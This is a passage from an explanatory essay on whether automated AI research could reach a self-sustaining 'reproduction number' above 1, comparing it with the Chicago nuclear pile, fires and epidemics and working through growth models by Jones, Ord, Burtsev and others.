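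| Fuel | Improvements still to be found, and the chips to test them on |
| Delayed neutrons | Slow steps in the loop, such as large training runs |
| Control rods | Limits on chips, on experiments, or on using models for research |

The comparison holds well for generations, since each AI system helps to create the next. Ord applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even when humans still do almost all the work. That case resembles a pile far below critical, where most of the neutrons come straight from the source.

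A subcritical pile also illustrates how AI could speed up research without self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's staff would make ten improvements a round on their own, and every two improvements lead to one more in the next round. The total would settle at twenty a round, twice the former pace, for as long as the staff kept working. If they stopped, progress would soon fade.

However, "critical" means something different in the two cases. A reactor with a k of 1 runs at constant power, but an AI laboratory with an R of 1 would keep growing exponentially, because it would make the same number of 1% gains in every round and these gains compound.

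The slow parts of AI development are a plausible counterpart to delayed neutrons. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, data and the enhancements that developers add after the main training. Some of these changes need a new training run that lasts months, while others take days. Delayed neutrons keep a reactor controllable only while the chain reaction needs them to sustain itself. Long training runs would likewise limit the pace of AI development only while the feedback loop needed them. If quick software changes led to enough further quick changes to sustain the loop on their own, it would be like a prompt critical reactor, and long training runs would no longer hold it back.

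The comparison is weaker for control rods. Fermi's group had tested their cadmium strips and knew that any one of them would stop the reaction. The safety rods were also attached to weights and fell in automatically when the neutron count passed a limit. A company can take chips away from AI research or stop using its newest model, but nobody has measured how far either step would lower R. The company also has to decide to take that step, probably when the research is going best.

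### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that a pile's k depends on its size, materials and arrangement, and at low power does not change with the number of neutrons. The neutron count in Chicago therefore rose with a constant doubling time. In AI research, a more capable model might be better at turning one improvement into the next, in which case the doubling time would shrink. Progress sustained by people and chips might therefore push a subcritical AI loop over its threshold, whereas adding neutrons cannot make a subcritical pile critical.

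The effect can also run the other way, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose a round of research yields ten improvements, and the multiplier starts at 1.2 but falls by 0.1 each round as the easy ideas run out. The following rounds yield 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9 and 9.5. The laboratory starts above the threshold and falls below it without anyone intervening.

A running reactor can change its own k. Designers prefer reactors whose k falls as they get hotter, and heating of the fuel can end a rapid rise in power. Reactors also use up their fuel over time. But at half a watt the Chicago pile hardly warmed, and it used a negligible amount of uranium. Its operators only had to move a rod by a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure. AI research, by contrast, might change its own multiplier considerably within a few rounds.

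Another difference is that physicists could measure k. From tests on the smaller piles, they estimated that k for an infinitely large pile would be 1.067 with uranium metal and 1.039 with the main type of oxide. Fermi later judged that such tests gave values about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is small, but it is several times larger than the 0.0006 by which the finished pile's k exceeded 1. So even with good measurements of the parts, the group needed the counts from the growing pile to find the critical layer.

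AI researchers have nothing comparable. In 2013 Yudkowsky could only pose the returns on cognitive reinvestment as open questions, and most of the estimates of R that Chan and his co-authors used still have ranges that run from below 1 to above it. An engineer that uncertain about k couldn't say whether a pile would go critical. R is also harder to estimate because improvements in AI differ greatly in how much they help with the next one, whereas neutrons are much alike.

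Leaks also affect a pile and a laboratory differently. A pile loses the neutrons that escape through its surface, which weakens the chain reaction more in a small pile than in a large one. A laboratory can still use an idea that has leaked to another, so leaks don't weaken its own loop in the same way, though they do help its rivals catch up, as Hanson expected.

Finally, the two processes run at very different speeds. If one pass around the AI loop took three months, the number of improvements per round would take about 17 years to double at a multiplier of 1.01. The same multiplier would double a reactor's power in a hundredth of a second. Predicting how suddenly a system above the threshold will grow therefore requires knowing its generation time and how far above the threshold it is.

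### Fire and epidemics

In an article for the tenth anniversary of the experiment, reprinted in the U.S. Department of Energy's history, Fermi compared the chain reaction to a rubbish heap that catches fire by itself. Small parts begin to burn and ignite others, and when enough of them are hot, the whole heap bursts into flame. He compared the cadmium rods to a pipe of cold water running through the heap.

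Fire is in some ways a better model for AI than the pile is. A fire produces the heat it needs to spread. A large flame dries and warms the material around it, so it can spread through a damp heap in which a match would go out. Whether a fire sustains itself therefore depends on its size as well as on the heap. If AI research works like this, a certain level of capability could matter a great deal, as Good supposed, because a weaker system would fail to sustain self-improvement in the same laboratory with the same chips. A supercritical pile has no such minimum, since a few neutrons are usually enough to start it. A fire also uses up its fuel, much as AI research might run out of improvements to find. The comparison with fire is less useful for prediction, because no single number measured in advance can predict how a mixed heap of rubbish will burn.

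Epidemics have such a number, and the term "reproduction number" comes from them. It is the average number of people each infected person infects. As in a pile, an outbreak fades when the number is below 1, although travellers who bring in new cases can keep it going indefinitely. Unlike k in the Chicago pile, the number falls as the outbreak proceeds, because fewer people can still catch the disease. If each case would infect two others in a population with no immunity, the number drops to 1 once half the people are immune, assuming everyone mixes at random. The shrinking pool of people to infect is a fair counterpart to the shrinking pool of easy improvements. But in the simplest epidemic model, a disease doesn't get better at spreading as it spreads, whereas people worry that AI could get better at improving itself as it improves. Real diseases can produce variants that spread more easily,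 but only by chance, while AI companies are trying to make AI better at improving AI.

The timescale is also closer to that of AI research. One generation of a disease often takes days or weeks, which gives people time to change their behaviour and so alter the number. They may still react late, because infected people take time to develop symptoms and get tested. An outbreak can therefore grow for some time before case counts show it.

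## Under what condition does the feedback loop sustain itself?

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the pace of research in a whole economy. Researchers now apply it to the efficiency of AI algorithms. If AI also supplies the research labour, the critical threshold follows in a few lines of algebra.

### From Jones's equation to R

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. In Ord's notation, the equation is

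gain in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

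growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as A rises, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. In Jones's model, a growing population supplies them, and better technology helps the population grow. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. Kremer's equations for this loop between people and ideas also reach infinity at a definite date.

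With AI, the loop doesn't have to wait for people to be born and educated. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, C. The number of AI researchers it can run is then proportional to C × A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many. (This assumes that the gain makes AI cheaper to run as well as to train.) Putting C × A in place of L gives

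growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

A 1% gain in efficiency gives the laboratory 1% more AI labour, which speeds up research by λ%, but it also makes the next gain β% harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and acceleration sustains itself; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The reproduction number is therefore R = λ/β.

The number of chips affects the growth rate but not R. Doubling the chips once makes progress 1.52 times as fast whether R is 0.8 or 1.2. In this respect the equation differs from a nuclear pile, where adding uranium raises k. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds the same in a more general model. A well-funded laboratory below the threshold can therefore make faster progress than a poorer one above it.

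### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which by itself would multiply the growth rate of efficiency by 1.52. But new ideas also become harder to find, which slows growth. If β is 0.75, this effect multiplies the growth rate by 0.59, so overall the rate falls by 10% with each doubling. If β is 0.5, the effect multiplies it by 0.71, and the rate rises by 7%.

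| β | R | Growth rate after ten doublings (start = 1) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.5 years | 16.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |

With an R of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 years. The equation must fail well before then, because by year 14 it implies 40 doublings, a trillionfold gain.

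### The same threshold in other papers

Ord combines the powers of A into a single exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, so the yearly gain in A is proportional to A^r. This exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Cunningham and colleagues add up two paths by which efficiency affects further gains in efficiency. In the first, past discoveries directly make the next one easier or harder, with an elasticity of 1 − β. In the second, better algorithms make more capable AI models, which do more research. Multiplying the elasticities along this second path gives λ in the simple case above. They call the sum of the two paths the total elasticity, and it equals 1 + λ − β, the same as Ord's exponent.

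They also rearrange the condition into a ratio. Subtracting the direct path from both sides and dividing by β gives

R = λ × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) ÷ β

When AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the two responses multiply to 1, so the expression reduces to λ/β. The full expression also covers a laboratory where AI does only part of the work, or where better algorithms do little to improve the abilities that research requires.

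Burtsev considers a laboratory that finds an extra 1% improvement by luck. Its lead over the path it would otherwise have followed shrinks below the threshold and grows above it. Burtsev's reproduction number is χa/σ, where a is the boost that more capable AI could give to research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that boost that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which progress gets harder. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χa is λ and σ is β. The delay before an improvement leads to better research affects the speed of growth above the threshold, but not where the threshold lies.

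The fraction χ does not measure how little people do. It can be high in a laboratory with many human reviewers if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous system if most of the system's results fail their tests.

| Quantity | With β = 0.75 | With β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R = λ/β | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Ord's exponent | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Total elasticity in Cunningham and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.1 |
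| Burtsev's reproduction number | 0.8 | 1.2 |

All four quantities cross 1 together, but they aren't interchangeable elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, R is 2 while Ord's exponent is 1.3. The notation adds to the confusion because the same letters have different meanings in different papers. Ord uses r for the exponent, Burtsev uses r for the basic pace of research without feedback, and Cunningham's group uses R for research effort. Burtsev's λ is a growth rate unrelated to duplicated work.

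Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but we can estimate their ratio from past growth rates. While people do the research and efficiency grows at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, or efficiency growth would speed up or slow down. So λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every 1.2 years, the ratio is 1.2, and that would be R after full automation.

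Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. The data behind such estimates are highly uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues add that the method is reliable only while growth is steady, so it would begin to fail just as feedback from AI became strong.

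### Do λ and β stay put?

Historical estimates come from a field with thousands of researchers, so applying them to millions or billions of AI researchers assumes that λ stays the same. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test each improvement before the next could build on it. If λ were constant, however, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

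Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the equation, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this coordination technology. If coordination technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the condition from Jones's equation still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make it rise indefinitely.

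A ratio below 1 in the historical data would therefore still rule out an explosion driven by software alone, but a ratio above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every experiment log. That could greatly increase the number that can usefully work at once, though not without limit. He suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one fixed problem, such as training a small language model faster, until the extra agents mostly repeat what others have done.

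The simple equation also leaves out how good the AI researchers are and includes only their number. Ord calls what it describes a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because AI could also use its research to become more intelligent. Trammell agrees that limits on parallel work would not stop AI from developing better judgement about which research to do.

β can change too. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder without bound as the limit comes closer, so R eventually falls towards zero. In one of his scenarios R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he places halfway between today's AI and the limit. The short spell above the threshold still leaves a lasting lead, and AGI arrives after 12.9 years instead of 24. A new kind of model could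 move the limit further out and push R up again.

Progress can also come in short spurts even when the part that AI improves has plenty of room for improvement, as in the chip-software example from Cunningham and colleagues. If training needs two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency would only double even if that process came to need no computing at all. Cunningham's group expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as in making models less costly to run, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. This unevenness makes spurts of progress likely.

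### Full automation below the threshold

In Jones's equation, full automation of research can cause a large burst of progress that slowly fades. Good had assumed instead that a machine able to do the research would set off an explosion.

Suppose that a laboratory's human staff double efficiency once a year. AI then takes over all the research, and the laboratory's chips can run ten times as many AI researchers as there were people. With λ = 0.6, progress becomes about four times as fast (10^0.6). With β = 0.75, R is 0.8, so the loop does not sustain itself and progress starts to slow immediately. Efficiency still doubles 3.3 times in the first year, 2.5 times in the second and 2.0 times in the third. Progress takes about seven years to slow to its old pace. By then efficiency has risen ten-thousandfold, compared with about 150-fold if people had continued at their old pace.

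The burst in this example comes from the sudden tenfold increase in labour, which doesn't depend on R. R determines whether the higher speed lasts, so a regulator that monitored only R would miss the burst. Similarly, if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a company would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord thinks would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

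Even weak feedback can matter over a long period. In the mildest of Burtsev's scenarios with feedback, R never rises above about 0.18, yet AGI arrives after 21.3 years instead of the 24 it takes without feedback. Artificial superintelligence, which Burtsev places four-fifths of the way to the limit, arrives about 22 years sooner. He chose the settings to show how the model behaves and doesn't offer the dates as forecasts.

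R can also pass 1 while people still do some of the research. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, so that 1% more AI labour adds 0.9% to total research effort. R is then 0.9 × λ/β, which is 1.08 when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so the loop sustains itself. If 1% more AI labour added only 0.8%, R would be 0.96, just below the threshold. Both figures assume that the remaining human work doesn't hold up everything else, an assumption that may well be wrong.

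### Chips and money

So far we have assumed a fixed supply of chips. But better AI could also help design better chips, and companies could use their earnings from AI to buy more of them. Either would create another feedback loop in addition to the one through software.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as an "innovation network", in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software lets chip designers do more, and better chips run more AI software researchers. Economic growth adds a second kind of feedback, since higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single sector passes the threshold by itself.

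Hardware matters a great deal in this model because returns to chip research have diminished slowly. Thorstad's figures for semiconductors, about five doublings of transistors per doubling of research effort, imply a λ/β of about 5, much higher than the estimates for AI software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in a companion article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary goods production.

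They also find that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. At 8%, the long-run growth rate of output would merely double, so most of the increase in growth comes between 8% and 13%. The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that plentiful AI work in some tasks can make up for scarce human work in others. Where it can't, extra AI work contributes less and less, and growth trails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They think such bottlenecks are important.

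In an illustrative simulation without these bottlenecks, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. Just above the threshold, the same model could take many decades to reach infinite growth. The 13% result therefore concerns whether growth would eventually explode, and is of little use for predicting when.

Cunningham's group work out how money changes the threshold, assuming that purchases of chips and data rise in step with income. They add together the feedback through software, the effect of buying more chips and data for training, and the effect of buying more chips for research. The loop sustains itself if the total exceeds 1.

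For example, suppose a laboratory has an R of 0.8 from software alone, a 1% gain in capability raises its revenue by 0.2%, and 1% more computing for training raises capability by 1%. Spending on training then adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and chips that run more AI researchers add another 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The total is 1.16, so the laboratory has crossed the threshold with no change in its algorithms or its researchers. In principle, the training part of the loop could sustain itself even if algorithms never improved, as long as better models earned enough to pay for much larger ones.

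Whether this counts as *self-sustaining* acceleration depends on where the money for chips comes from. Chips bought with AI revenue are part of the loop, and so are chips bought with investors' money if the investors put in more because the models have improved. Any other investment is an outside input. AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors, so a laboratory could appear to have crossed the threshold and then slow down when its funding slowed.

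Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates a probability of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration on its own once AI has automated the research, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It considers acceleration more likely still when all three loops operate together. These estimates are based on qualitative arguments rather than measurement, and they cover only whether progress would accelerate. The loops that pass through factories and the wider economy are slower than the software loop.

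### Laboratories that improve one another

AI companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use some of the same tools. An improvement at one company can therefore speed up research at another, and part of the benefit may return to the first. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even if each laboratory on its own is below it.

Take two laboratories, each with an R of 0.7 on its own. Left alone, a gain worth 1 leads to further gains of 0.7, then 0.49, and fades away. Now suppose that each gain at one laboratory also leads to gains worth 0.4 at the other. If Laboratory 1 makes the first discovery, the gains on each pass around the loop are:

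| | Start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Laboratory 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Both together | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Laboratory 1 without any transfer | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The joint R is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the total grows by 10% on every pass. By the third pass, the two laboratories benefit almost equally, whichever made the discovery. With more laboratories or uneven transfers, the joint R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or square table, containing all the numbers. This eigenvalue is the factor by which gains eventually grow on each pass.

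Sharing raises the joint R only if both laboratories benefit from it. If Laboratory 2 learned from Laboratory 1 but gave nothing back, the joint R would stay at 0.7, no matter how much Laboratory 2 learned. If the transfers were 0.8 one way and 0.05 the other, the joint R would be 0.7 + √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.9, still below the threshold, even though the two transfers add up to more than in the first example. A laboratory that learns from others but publishes nothing therefore adds little to the joint R.

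Burtsev compares three such networks in simulations. In the secretive network, laboratories have strong loops of their own and exchange little, and the leader starts exactly at its own threshold. In the open network, every laboratory starts below the threshold, and they exchange a great deal but put in 20% less research effort. The open network reaches AGI after 9.8 years and superintelligence 2.8 years later, compared with 10.4 and 6.1 years for the secretive one. A third network, of competing blocs that share unevenly and put in 20% more effort than the secretive network, reaches AGI first, after 9.0 years, and superintelligence 4.4 years later. These results show that money and effort are a poor guide to how close an industry is to the threshold, but because the inputs are invented, they don't establish whether openness is dangerous in practice.

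This complicates Hanson's picture of AI projects that trade improvements and speed up together, because trading could push the group over a threshold that no member would reach alone. It also complicates monitoring, because every company could correctly report an R of 0.7 while the industry's joint R was 1.1. An auditor would therefore also have to measure what passes between companies.

### Better at research, but at little else

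The condition for self-sustaining acceleration involves only abilities that help improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities and distinguish them from *broad* capabilities, which determine what AI can do in the rest of the economy. In this version of the model, broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms but don't feed back into AI research, so they don't appear in R.

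Growth in broad capability might therefore slow while research accelerates, depending on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to broad capability. In the example with an R of 1.2, the growth rate of efficiency rises by 0.1% for every 1% gain in efficiency. Suppose the share that carries over falls by 0.2% for every 1% gain. After ten doublings of efficiency, efficiency grows twice as fast as at the start, but the share is only a quarter of its initial value, so broad capability grows half as fast. If a 1% gain in efficiency initially raised broad capability by 1%, broad capability would never exceed about 150 times its starting level, even as efficiency went to infinity in the equation.

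Such a split could happen if large-scale training is enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, while other skills depend on data that nobody has. A computer can often check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it can't check a legal strategy or a diplomatic plan this way. Ord notes that in fields without such checks, even a system with unlimited computing power might perform worse than people.

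Some measures of narrow ability could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI works on a given kind of task before it makes a mistake. If the AI stopped making mistakes, that time would become infinite, but its success rate would only have risen to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The AI might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas.

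Narrow and broad capabilities aren't as separate as they are in the model. Cunningham's group expect narrow acceleration to cover other work with answers that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the economy, though very unevenly. An AI trying to score well on narrow tests might also discover how models can learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use. These better algorithms would then help with the broad skills for which data had been missing, and those skills could start to accelerate too.

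## How fast would growth be above the threshold, and would the crossing be visible?

In Jones's equation, applied to AI, every gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. A real laboratory has to test an improvement, build it into a new model and start using that model before it helps with the next improvement. This delay leaves the threshold at R = 1 but changes how growth behaves above it. Growth just above the threshold is slow enough to look like ordinary progress, and even well above it, growth can be enormous without becoming infinite in finite time.

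### A loop with a delay

Burtsev's model includes this delay, which he sets at half a year in the main scenarios. A laboratory's people and chips determine a baseline research rate, which better AI multiplies. As before, R is the strength of that boost (the gain) times the fraction that survives into the successor, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder.

Take again the laboratory that gets 1% ahead by luck. Being further along, it immediately finds the next step harder, so the lead starts to shrink. Half a year later, its better AI begins to speed up research, which works in the other direction. The lead soon settles into growing or shrinking at a yearly rate g that satisfies

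g + s = s × R × e^(−g × delay)

Here s is the speed of progress multiplied by the rate at which progress gets harder. If s is 1 per year, research productivity would fall about 2.7-fold every year without feedback. The last factor is there because today's feedback depends on how large the lead was half a year ago.

With s at 1 per year and a delay of half a year, the equation gives:

| R | Yearly growth rate of the lead (g) | Lead after 6 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
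|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.07 | 0.61% | 0.64% | 0.56% | 0.48% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.61% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 1.1 | 0.065 | 0.61% | 0.70% | 0.79% | 0.90% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.61% | 0.97% | 2.8% | 8.1% |

A lead eventually vanishes if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1, but the growth rate passes smoothly through zero at R = 1, so the difference is slight at first. For six months all four laboratories look the same, since no feedback has reached any of them. After a year, the laboratory with an R of 0.9 and the one with 1.1 differ by 0.06 percentage points, far too little for a benchmark to show. At an R of 1.1, the lead takes more than six years to regain its original 1%. Fermi's group had a similar problem with a pile close to critical, but they could leave the control rod where it was and wait, whereas an AI laboratory's R is unlikely to stay the same for six years.

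A clear acceleration would therefore probably appear some time after the crossing, when R had risen well above 1. At an R of 2, a lead doubles every 1.3 years.

### What more research effort can do

More people and chips make the feedback act faster. If research ran ten times as fast, so that s was 10 per year, the lead would grow by 0.16 a year instead of 0.065 at an R of 1.1, and by 1.17 instead of 0.53 at an R of 2. Below the threshold, faster research would make a lead fade faster. A laboratory with more people and chips would therefore find out sooner which side of the threshold it was on, but the extra resources would not move it across.

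These increases are much less than tenfold because the delay limits g. However fast the research, g can't exceed ln R divided by the delay. For an R of 2 and a delay of half a year, the limit is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 per year. At that rate, the lead doubles with each half-year pass around the loop, so it quadruples every year. Only a higher R or a shorter delay could raise the limit. With the same R and a delay of three months, it would be 2.8 per year, or a sixteenfold increase each year.

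### Five scenarios

The equation for a small lead holds only while R stays roughly constant. Burtsev therefore simulates the whole path in five cases that differ only in the gain. Capability runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of the current approach, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The surviving fraction starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves. Burtsev chose the baseline rate so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive after 24 years, in 2050, broadly in line with surveys of experts.

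| Gain | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.3 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The two strongest cases begin above the threshold, so they can't show what a crossing would look like. Only the case with a gain of 3 crosses it. R passes 1 when capability is about 11% of the way to the limit and falls below 1 again at about 30%, with no dramatic change at either point.

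Feedback below the threshold still saves decades. With a gain of 3, R stays below 1 all the way from AGI to superintelligence, yet the transition takes 12 years instead of 72. The laboratory keeps the research speed it has already gained, even though new gains no longer multiply.

The table also suggests that the date of AGI would be a poor guide to the speed of what follows. Raising the gain from 3 to 6 brings AGI forward by four and a half years, but it cuts the gap between AGI and superintelligence from twelve years to less than three. In the strongest case, that gap is shorter than the half-year delay before new AI contributes to research, so the research that leads to superintelligence depends entirely on pre-AGI systems. In that case, a laboratory that waited to see how its AGI affected research would find out only after superintelligence had arrived.

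The settings are illustrative, because no direct measurement constrains the gain, how quickly the surviving fraction rises, or how steeply difficulty increases. The range from 53 years to under six months shows how much the outcome depends on these unknown quantities.

### How an episode ends and another begins

In these scenarios, difficulty doubles each time the remaining room for improvement halves. The surviving fraction can't exceed 1, so it can't rise enough to offset this indefinitely, and R eventually falls towards zero however strong the gain. With a gain of 6, R drops below 1 about two-thirds of the way to the limit, between AGI and superintelligence. With a gain of 15, it drops below 1 only after superintelligence.

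A breakthrough could restart the process. In the case with a gain of 3 at the moment of AGI, half the room is left at that point and R is about 0.75. If a new architecture doubled the remaining room, difficulty would halve and R would jump to about 1.5, even though the AI had not become better at research. Self-sustaining acceleration would resume until the laboratory had used up about a third of the new room.

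Progress could therefore come in several bursts, with slower years between them. A slowdown after a burst would show that one approach was running out, but it wouldn't rule out another burst. The model also doesn't specify where breakthroughs come from. If AI could find new approaches as well as exploit old ones, it might prolong its own rapid progress.

### Why growth in steps stays finite

Even if improvements never ran out, growth could reach infinity at a definite date only if it met Ord's condition that the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. The reason is easier to see if we model growth as a series of steps instead of a smooth curve.

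Suppose each pass around the loop adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If capability instead grows continuously at a rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity in the time of a single pass, while the stepwise version has only doubled. Continuous growth is faster because each small gain compounds immediately. With passes of fixed length, capability is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many passes have finished and each added a finite amount.

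Finite growth can still be extremely fast. If each pass took half a year, capability would rise more than three-million-fold in two and a half years. The doubling time would fall from six months during the first pass to about two weeks during the fifth, even though each pass would still take half a year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero therefore doesn't prove that there will be a finite-time singularity.

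*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for smooth growth with a delay. In its model, any fixed delay prevents a singularity, no matter how short the delay is or how far R is above 1. In the long run, each delay period multiplies the *logarithm* of capability by R. With an R of 2, a tenfold gain would become hundredfold one period later, then ten-thousandfold, then hundred-million-fold. The logarithm grows exponentially at a rate of ln R divided by the delay, the same limit that Burtsev found for a small lead.

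Even without a delay, some equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but always finite, for example when the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred that form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord regards it as a narrow special case in smooth models, since a small change in the assumptions restores the singularity. In models with discrete steps, growth normally stays finite.

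### Solomonoff, Moravec and shrinking generations

The idea that faster machines could shorten the loop is old. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. AI able to do their work would add to that number. Once there were as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, so the same budget would buy still more artificial scientists.

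Solomonoff's equations reach infinity after 4.6 years if the first year's spending would buy, at the initial price, as much AI labour as the whole human computer science community supplies. They take 11.1 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the self-improvement loop.

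The growth is also concentrated near the end. In the 11-year case, the combined community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the date when the model makes it infinite, and a hundred times about six weeks before. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, but he still thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

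Ord simplifies this to a series in which the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year, then half a year and so on, which gives the same four-year limit as Chalmers's example. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that machine speed needn't double with each generation for there to be a finite limit. It's enough for speed to rise with the square of the generation number, so that the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first and the third is 9 times as fast. If speed rises only in proportion to the generation number, to 2 times and then 3 times, there is no finite limit.

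| Speed of the nth generation | First four generation times (years) | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | 2,000 years | Infinite |
| n times the first | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 5.9 years | 15 years | Infinite |
| n² times the first | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13 | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| Doubles each time | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |

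In the second row the generation time shrinks to zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. Ord proves that a stepwise model has a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the passes continue. Capability can grow without limit even when each pass adds less than the one before, such as 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. But if the generation times don't add up to a finite total, there is no singularity, however much each pass adds.

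The third and fourth rows would require a laboratory to finish its thousandth generation almost immediately after the one before. Chip generations take far longer, because each one needs new designs, more research and sometimes new factories. Forethought ranks the software loop as having the shortest delays and the chip production loop as having the longest. Ord puts the delay at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for better large-scale training, and seconds for a better scaffold.

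The fastest self-improvement loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but Ord expects it to run out of useful changes soon if the underlying model stays the same. Training runs can become shorter too, but they would probably reach a minimum at some point. For these reasons, Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

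### How predictable would the date be?

Discoveries arrive irregularly, but the models so far treat progress as a predictable curve. Li and colleagues study a version without delay, in which improvements arrive at random but more often as AI gets better, and each one multiplies capability. Randomness doesn't move the threshold, so capability is still certain to reach infinity in finite time if R is above 1, and certain not to if R is 1 or below. Above the threshold, the model gives a range of possible dates for reaching infinity instead of a single date.

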